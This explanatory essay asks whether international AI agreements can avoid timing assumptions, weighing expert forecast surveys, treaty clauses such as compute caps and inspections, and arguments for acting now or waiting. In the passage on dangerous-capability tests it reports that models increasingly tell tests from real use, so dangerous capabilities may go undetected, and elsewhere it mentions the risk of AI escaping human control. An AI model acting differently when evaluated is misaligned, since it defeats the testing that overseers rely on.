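# Can international coordination on AI be designed without assuming when transformative AI will arrive?

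## What would it mean for an AI agreement not to assume a date?

Since the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments have signed declarations on AI and set up scientific panels to study it, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit its development. Much of this effort concerns systems more capable than any that exist now. Nobody knows when they will arrive. Some heads of AI companies expect them within a few years, while other experts expect them to take decades. States that disagree this much could still sign an agreement that names no year, but its rules can depend on timing even if they contain no date. For example, an inspectorate that takes ten years to set up is no help against a danger five years away.

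### What the forecasts are about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these at a given time. Developers build them by running enormous calculations on specialised chips. Compute is the computing power this takes, and researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

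Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work, though some writers set a higher bar. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the word for systems that exceed what whole groups of humans can do across a very broad range of tasks. The term "transformative AI" instead describes an effect on the world. Its common definition, given in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

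A timeline is a person's forecast of when one of these things will happen. People tend to quote a single year, which hides most of what they believe. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he puts 80% of his probability between 2027 and some point after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. The two medians aren't directly comparable, because Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

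*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasters often run together. First a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Then businesses and governments put it to use, and later it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power. The gaps between these events can be long. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, although software spreads much faster than wiring. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task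 and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

If a treaty imposed a duty that began "when AGI exists", two governments could disagree about whether they were legally bound by it yet. Ord, for example, mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that current frontier AI already qualifies as AGI, and he disagrees with it.

### Forms of coordination

Forms of international coordination on AI differ greatly in how much they require of states, and declarations require the least. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the declarations from the AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as soft law, which is not binding. It does the same for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Soft law can still be useful. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, took its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

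Shared science is another light form. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report by Bengio and colleagues, which makes no policy recommendations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments can also set up hotlines to tell one another quickly about serious AI incidents. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts institutions into seven types, and a hotline would fit best under "stabilization and emergency response".

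Binding treaties go further and usually need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a body that would set safety standards and might monitor compliance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one precedent. It also describes a joint safety project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a partnership to spread access to advanced AI.

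The most demanding proposals limit development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues expect states to reach this in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency.

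### Four kinds of timing assumption

A timing assumption is any part of an agreement that works only if transformative AI arrives within a certain range of dates or AI advances within a certain range of speeds. There are at least four kinds.

The obvious one is an arrival date. A plan to have safeguards ready by 2035 fails if the danger comes in 2030.

The second is a rate of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues cite a similar pace, a tenfold fall in training cost every two years. Any rule that fixes a quantity of compute depends on this rate, which may not hold. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress as a whole will slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

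People also disagree widely about warning time, the interval between a recognised sign of danger and the danger itself. Sarma and colleagues describe the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, on which "slow" means decades or centuries and "fast" means minutes to days. People who expect a gradual passage think weaker systems will visibly change the world first, while those who expect a rapid one think AI could speed up AI research inside a laboratory before outsiders notice anything.

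The last is lead time, the time a measure takes to negotiate, build and put into effect. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the IPCC, according to a critic whom Maas and Villalobos cite. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the worry that AI develops faster than institutions can respond among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI". But lead times vary a lot between measures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if given access, whereas most other methods need years of research first. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, but that states could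 probably evade checks built into or attached to chips until engineers solve a long list of problems.

Taking the date out of an agreement does not change the other three, which are speeds and durations that can vary independently of the date. AGI could come soon and be followed by years of gradual, visible improvement, or it could come in 2045 and be followed by a jump that takes weeks. A government that must build a safeguard after seeing a warning needs the warning time to be longer than the lead time, whether the year is 2028 or 2048.

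### An agreement with five clauses

Suppose a group of states signs an agreement with these terms:

- No one may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
- The agreement lasts five years.
- Inspectors visit large data centres once a year.
- If a test shows that a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must stop work on it and secure it against theft.
- Any party may withdraw with six months' notice.

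No clause says when transformative AI will arrive.

How long a compute cap works depends on the rate of progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can do under it. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach on the day of signing, a hundred times the cap. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the cap stops blocking that capability after log 100 / log *r* years. That is about 4.2 years if *r* = 3, before the agreement expires, and 6.6 years if *r* = 2, after it expires. A single discovery could also shorten this time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. At the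 threefold rate, another such discovery would take nearly two years off the schedule, whether it is optimistic or cautious. Because discoveries can have this effect, they want to restrict research as well as compute. They concede that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability would actually take.

The five-year term comes closest to assuming an arrival date. For a government that expects transformative AI in 2029, the term covers the years that matter. A government that expects it in 2050 would be accepting limits that lapse some two decades before they are needed, unless the parties renew them. Finke, who also recommends five years, wants the parties to use that time to set up an organisation that will propose conditions for loosening the limits. This assumes that five years is long enough, which the history of the IPCC gives some reason to doubt, since the organisation would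 have to settle disputed science.

Annual inspection is adequate only if little can go badly wrong within a year. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of compute as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, which could easily start and finish between two visits. Cameras and logs would help detect this, but the pace of the field is harder to deal with. Sarma and colleagues report that from 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own half the time doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it more than triples between annual inspections. Even the first *International AI Safety Report*, which only had to describe the technology, needed two interim updates in the autumn after its January 2025 publication because an annual cycle was too slow.

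The duty that follows a test result seems to depend least on dates, since it takes effect whenever the capability appears, but it relies heavily on warning time. The test must detect the capability before anyone can misuse it, and the developer must have time to act. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Results can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. And if securing a model against theft takes a year, a developer that starts on the day of the test result will finish a year after the protection was needed.

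The notice period in the withdrawal clause depends on how fast people can build data centres. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The quickest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the quickest one planned at gigawatt scale will take 12. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, and acknowledges that this assumes building times will not change. By the same reasoning, six months' notice is too long against the fastest builder. But the members who remain would prefer a longer notice period because it gives them more warning.

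### A weak and a strong form of the question

The question of whether an agreement can avoid assumptions about timing has two forms. The weak form requires only that no party has to accept another's forecast. A state that expects transformative AI in 2029 and one that expects it in 2050 can both sign if each judges that it is better off in the agreement, though their reasons might differ. They might also share some timing assumptions, such as that compute requirements fall about threefold a year, but disagree about what that will lead to and when. The five-clause agreement could pass this test, though the state that expects transformative AI in 2050 might ask for something in return for accepting limits it thinks are premature.

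The strong form requires an agreement to work equally well whenever AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between investments that are robust across scenarios, such as the expertise to evaluate AI systems, and strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. Nearly every clause of the five-clause agreement fails the strong test. Any agreement that needs preparation also fails if the test is taken literally, since AI could arrive before the preparation is done. Some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that if those leaders are right, much of the institution-building that RAND recommends may come too late. A more useful version of the strong form would therefore measure how wide a range of arrival dates and speeds an agreement can tolerate.

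## How far do experts disagree about timing, and does it depend on where they are?

The range of arrival dates an agreement has to tolerate depends partly on how much its parties disagree about timing. There is some evidence that researchers from Asia expect advanced AI decades sooner than researchers from North America do. If governments differed in the same way, Chinese negotiators would feel much more urgency than American ones.

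### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues ran in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so it is a more demanding standard than AGI.

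Each respondent either named the years by which they put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, or estimated the chance for each of three given years. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found when the average reached 50%. That was 45 years away for the whole group, but 30 for Asian respondents and 74 for North Americans. China and the United States had the most respondents, and the figure was 28 years for China (roughly 2044) and 76 for the United States (roughly 2092).

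The team classed people as Asian if they had been undergraduates at a university in Asia, and many of them were working or studying elsewhere by 2016. Someone who left Beijing after a first degree and then spent ten years in California would count as Chinese. The comparison is therefore between people who were undergraduates in different places, not between the research communities of China and the United States.

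The groups were also small. About 260 people answered the question on high-level machine intelligence. If their backgrounds matched those of all respondents, roughly 80 had studied in Asia and 65 in North America, with fewer still in China or the United States alone. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap. After the team adjusted for gender, seniority, citations and the form of the question, North Americans' forecasts were still almost three times as long as Asians'.

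The team also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs. These are the years from 2016 until a 50% chance of that, by region of first degree:

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

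Asians and North Americans agreed almost exactly on the timing for truck driving and disagreed mostly about distant events. Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers decades earlier than the other two groups did, so their forecasts didn't consistently fall between the others. The Asian forecasts are also inconsistent, because they have machines taking over all occupations five years before AI research, which is itself an occupation. Small groups' forecasts a century ahead seem to be very noisy.

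### Later surveys

Later surveys found the gap again, but the evidence is uneven. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts that 296 researchers gave in a survey begun in late 2019. Those who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 49%, but they seem to have read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficients in their results convert to a difference of 38% or 39%.

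That result is fragile, and Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites it to mention that it would not survive a correction for the number of factors they tested. Their text and table are also inconsistent about whether it holds once the analysis includes every factor. They warn that guessing nationality from a first degree can be wrong up to 20% of the time. Their definition of human-level AI, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, was also easier to meet. AI Impacts says in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that this makes much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own.

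The two repeats that kept the original definition are the better ones, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found in both years that people with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2023 the Asian group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. That comparison included 624 people who had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America, so small samples are no longer much of a concern.

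The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are not directly comparable. The 2016 figure compares Asians with North Americans only, while the 2023 figure compares Asians with all other respondents, including Europeans. Grace and colleagues give no 2023 figure for Asians and North Americans alone. The gap probably still shrank somewhat, because the forecast for all respondents fell from 45 years away to 24.

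It isn't clear why the gap exists. People who move overseas to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, for example, in which case we could infer little from the gap about those who stay. The Asian group was no less worried about AI, with a median probability of 10% that it would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

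### Forecasts in 2026

All these surveys predate most of the AI systems now in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent results, from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. The institute's summary doesn't break the answers down by region.

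LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

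These dates leave out the 20% chance that panelists never reach agreement this century, so they don't imply even odds of AGI by 2050. Multiplying each date's probability by the 80% chance of agreement gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The dates also describe how unsure a typical expert is, not how far experts disagree with one another. An expert whose quartiles are 26 years apart already holds the kind of broad timeline that Toby Ord recommends.

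Individuals disagree, and some have changed their minds quickly. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In November 2026 Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

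Even the slower of these two forecasts is ten years earlier than the LEAP median, though the event it predicts sounds at least as demanding as LEAP's version of AGI. Part of the difference may be that the panel answered in the spring, before some of the advances that changed Patel's view. Two people who debate AI in public are also not a representative sample.

Forecasts from formal models vary even more than people's forecasts do. Grace and colleagues list median dates from several models, ranging from 2052 for one based on comparisons with biology to later than 3000 for one based on the rate of new insights. They also report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from 2039 for forecasts made in 2023 to 2031 for those made in 2025.

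### The record of past forecasts

One way to choose between forecasts is to check how earlier ones turned out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by different groups. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

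Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in 2025 that AI would score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models had reached 94% by September.

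While the LEAP survey was still open, AI came close to a level that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by then, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

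Over a longer period, experts' forecasts have erred in both directions. In 2016, the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date barely moved in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023. Yet Grace and colleagues found that later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, that the team had asked about in 2016. By that measure, the 2016 experts had been too optimistic about most of these tasks.

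The failed predictions are a reason to suspect that the LEAP median of 2050 is too late, but a weaker one than it might seem from how many there are. All of Todd's cases come from the same 18 months, and a single burst of unexpectedly fast progress would have made nearly everyone's forecasts too slow at once. Revenue and test scores over a year or two are also very different from the last and hardest steps towards AGI, which could delay it for a long time.

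Outsiders suspect company heads of hype more often than any other group. Company heads do have a commercial interest in short timelines, but on this evidence it has distorted their near-term predictions only a little. Some of them expect AGI in one to four years. If those forecasts slipped by the same proportion as the predictions in Todd's scoring, AGI would take between one and 12 years. A pattern found over months may not hold over years, but even 12 years from now is around the date by which LEAP's median expert sees only a one-in-five chance.

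### The effect of wording

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when AI could automate every task and others when it could automate every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This gap came from the wording of the questions and is larger than any between regions.

The 69-year difference seems inconsistent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate makes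 full automation seem further away, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They also found a gap of more than sixty years in both 2016 and 2022.

Smaller changes to the questions also shift the answers. In 2023, people asked to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people asked for the chance by certain years put the same point 34 years away. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports a similar gap in the first survey. Asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median respondent said in 40 years, but asked for the chance of it in 40 years, the median respondent said 30%. When the questions about jobs came first, the median chance of full automation within 20 years was 0.01%, compared with the 10% people gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence.

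This makes the regional gap harder to interpret. The gap appeared among people who answered the same questions, so differences in wording didn't cause it. But if rephrasing a question can move a forecast by decades, most of these researchers probably don't have a firm date in mind, and the difference between the regional averages may not reflect settled views. Researchers may also not notice that they disagree. Grace reports that more than half of the 2016 respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about timing.

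It also means that officials could disagree only because their advisers read different forecasts from the same survey. A labour ministry that used the forecast for occupations and a defence ministry that used the one for tasks would get dates 69 years apart.

### Researchers and company heads in China

The regional gap is based on where people took their first degrees, so it is weak evidence about researchers who work in China. A survey conducted in China suggests the opposite, if anything. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 usable responses between May and July 2021 from a questionnaire released publicly and shared on the messaging service WeChat. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or worked in AI development. The question was about "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence.

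Most respondents thought strong AI was possible, but not soon. The most popular date was 2050, and the next most popular was "after 2120". Among 63 participants who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies, fewer than 5% thought AI could reach human level by 2030. Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than their foreign colleagues.

Their comparison is loose, though. They set the 89% of their respondents who chose a date, which seems to include everyone who picked "after 2120", beside a 90% figure of about 2109 from an earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The first percentage is a share of respondents, while the second is a probability that experts assigned. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 as their median year for even odds, so it isn't obvious that the Chinese respondents expected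 later dates at all. The Chinese survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and many of its respondents worked in other fields. It is good evidence that people in China did not, in 2021, share the very early dates of the Asian-educated researchers in the 2016 survey, but it doesn't show what Chinese AI researchers expect now.

More recent views come mainly from public remarks. In March 2023 China Daily quoted Qiu, a Fudan University professor whose team had built the chatbot MOSS, as expecting AGI in "maybe five to 10 years". In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk collected statements from company heads. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek called AGI the company's destination, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba called it his company's ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that the most powerful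 AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

Most of these remarks express ambitions rather than forecasts, and someone can devote a company to AGI while thinking it is 20 years off. But the remarks do show that the disagreement between the heads of American AI companies and their critics has a counterpart inside China. ChinaTalk makes the similar point that both countries have people who think AGI is close and people who think it isn't.

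### What the signatories believe

Governments would have to consent to an agreement, but these surveys did not set out to sample ministers, diplomats or military planners. They are an imperfect guide even to the views of AI researchers. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, and in random samples of respondents and non-respondents, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents. That matters if people inside AI companies see progress earlier than academics do. Grace and colleagues checked whether such differences had distorted the results and found no sign of an effect large enough to change them much. They also note that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting.

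Officials may hold quite different views from the experts in their own countries. ChinaTalk found no clear sign in the evidence from early 2025 that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. They treated AI as a major priority but talked mostly about uses such as industrial automation. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* gives a similar, though anecdotal, account from a participant in many expert dialogues between China, the United States and Europe. American experts in these meetings describe an intense debate at home about when AGI will arrive, while official Chinese statements tend to be more cautious. The little direct evidence available therefore suggests that the government in Beijing is less impatient than the one in Washington, the opposite of what the 2016 survey might have led readers to expect.

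Even official statements are hard to interpret. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which already exists. ChinaTalk notes that an article in the party's newspaper a few months later explained it as AI that can do multiple tasks and didn't mention machines smarter than people. An American negotiator relying on a translation could easily mistake the statement for a forecast of artificial general intelligence.

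Spending isn't much clearer evidence of when a government expects AGI. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese state fund with $47 billion for semiconductors, which would make as much sense for a country that wanted chips for its factories and army as for one that expected AGI in five years. A government that thinks AGI is close might also play this down to avoid alarming a rival, or play it up to win concessions. Each side would probably have to negotiate without knowing the other's timeline, and might misjudge it even after asking.

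## Is disagreement about timing a reason to coordinate now or to wait?

Governments that disagree about when transformative AI will arrive could negotiate now or wait until events make the answer clearer. There are serious arguments for both, and most of them depend on how much warning there will be.

### An agreement that rests on nobody's forecast

One argument for negotiating despite the disagreement goes like this:

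1. Informed people disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and no government can show the others that its own forecast is right.
2. A government won't accept costly obligations that make sense only on a forecast it rejects.
3. So an agreement that many governments would join can't rest on any one forecast.

The first premise doesn't depend on the gap between regions that some surveys have found, because experts within a single country also disagree by decades. The second premise is too strong. A government that expects transformative AI in 2050 might accept inspections today in return for access to chips, without changing its forecast.

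The argument's main limitation is that it addresses what an agreement should contain but not when states should make one. A government could accept every step and still prefer to sign in 2036. To justify coordinating now, someone would also have to show that delay is harmful.

States may also disagree about how important AI is, which is a more basic question than when it will arrive. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that many governments haven't grasped its importance. Leicht's evidence is the reaction to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union, yet neither put up the fight Leicht would expect from governments that saw AI as vital to their security. They may just have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. But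 if Leicht is right, removing the dates from a treaty won't help much, because these governments would have little interest in the treaty.

### Broad timelines

Toby Ord gives a reason not to delay. His argument, in the Forethought essay on broad timelines, is roughly this:

1. Very capable people who know the evidence still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that most of the experts who disagree are wrong, so everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates.
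3. The uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us.
4. By then it will be too late for all but the crudest responses.
5. So governments should act now, and plan for the whole range.

Ord, whose own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, worries that a minister who hears "we don't know" will feel free to pick whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he adds that the town needs both an evacuation plan and a plan to build earthworks that divert the lava. An eruption within a year would leave no time to build the earthworks, but if the town only plans to evacuate, it wastes years it could have spent building them.

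The second premise seems right, and it mostly holds even for people known for confident views. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot. Since then, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier.

That convergence counts slightly against the third premise, because it shows that uncertainty can shrink long before it disappears. Ord also notes that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign of AGI within 30 years, whereas many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. A government that waited during that period would have learned something useful but lost time it could have spent on coordination.

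Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how AI progresses. In the interview, Ord is fairly hopeful that the United States and China will eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let leaders see the danger in existing systems instead of relying on abstract arguments. This is a reason to expect better terms later. But he also warns that AI research done by AI could squeeze five years of progress into one and skip the smaller accidents that usually prompt regulation. A government waiting for a warning might then get none it could use.

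People who accept broad timelines still disagree about how to act on them. One reader who replied to the Forethought essay on the forum LessWrong agreed with Ord's main claim but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans the same way, partly because it is easier to switch from a short-term plan to a long-term one than the reverse. Delaney makes an exception for work that requires many steps in sequence, and suggests that some international agreements may be like this. If so, governments should start on those agreements early, even if they mostly plan for the near term.

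Ord's advice is mainly for people choosing projects and careers. They can specialise, with some preparing for transformative AI in 2028 and others for 2045. Governments can divide their budgets in the same way, but a single treaty has to work whichever date turns out to be right.

### The veil of uncertainty

Another argument for acting early is that states may accept fairer rules before they know who will benefit from them. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan assumed only that people can't easily predict how a general and long-lasting rule will affect them, even when they know their place. For example, a dairy farmer will oppose a cut in the support price for milk but might accept a rule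 against political interference in any prices, because its overall effect on the farm is much harder to work out. People in this position tend to avoid rules that could be disastrous for them, which makes agreement easier.

The political scientist Oran Young cited both Rawls and the two economists in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), an account of how states bargain over natural resources and the environment. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), he explained that this "veil of uncertainty" comes from anything that makes it hard to predict how an institution will affect one's interests over time.

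Applied to AI, the argument is that fair rules are easier to agree on now than they will be later. It assumes that no state knows who will lead when transformative AI arrives, that a state that could end up ahead or behind will prefer rules it could live with in either position, and that the leader will become more obvious as AI advances.

But some countries are already ahead. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, American companies have a narrow lead at the frontier and dominate advanced chips, while Chinese companies are arguably ahead in industrial use and in adoption across the Global South. Most other countries can be fairly sure they won't build the first transformative system, so they mostly know which terms would suit them. They might want strict limits on the leaders or a guaranteed share of the benefits.

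It is uncertain whether the United States or China will develop transformative AI first, and the degree of uncertainty depends on the date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, the United States will very likely be first to transformative AI. If it happens by 2035, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. If it happens by 2045, the two are about equally likely to lead.

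The veil of uncertainty about who will lead depends on a timing assumption. An American president who expects transformative AI in 2027 has little reason to accept rules that would be fair to whoever comes second, while one who expects it in 2045 has a good reason. This weakens the argument for people who also expect short timelines, because the shorter the timeline, the less uncertainty there is about who leads.

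A broad forecast of when transformative AI will arrive leaves a government partly unsure whether it will be the stronger or weaker party. Suppose the US government gives three possible arrival dates equal weight and puts the chance of American leadership at 90%, 70% and 50% respectively. The overall chance is 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that the United States will have to live with the rules as the weaker party. That may be enough to make it want rules that protect the weaker party, but it may not be if American leaders think the gains from leading are large enough to justify the risk.

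The argument also favours long-lasting agreements. Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning relies on parties finding it hard to predict how rules will affect them, and a state can predict its position over the next five years much better than over the next 25. A short-term agreement that the parties can easily revise has other advantages, but it gives them less reason to be fair to one another.

### The Collingridge dilemma

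The usual theoretical case for waiting comes from David Collingridge. He argued in 1980 that when a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. "[B]y the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

People who want to delay rules tend to stress the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Negotiators in 2026 don't know what transformative AI will look like and could easily regulate the wrong thing. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. But the second half is a reason not to wait, since companies, investors and armies will by then depend on the technology and resist limits on it. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct later and choosing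 technologies that keep several options open, rather than waiting. For an AI agreement, this would favour starting early with rules that are easy to change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, and finds it less crippling in practice than his starkest statement of it suggests. Control often comes late and then catches up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up. Advocates of regulation often lose at first, but they tend to win as the harm grows and engineers find cheaper remedies.

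This is real evidence for waiting, but catching up later counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. People can reduce smog after they have produced it, but they may not be able to recover from AI that has escaped human control, the outcome that worries Ord and many others most.

Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of the dilemma, yet its safety record has been good. The article attributes this partly to the small number of plants, the competence of their operators and the several layers of protection that engineers could build into them. Frontier AI is somewhat similar to nuclear power in its concentration, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But it also fits a type of risk that the article finds harder to manage, in which capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. Once developers release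 a model's weights for anyone to download, the model is much more like a chemical recipe than a power station.

### Bad rules and lost benefits

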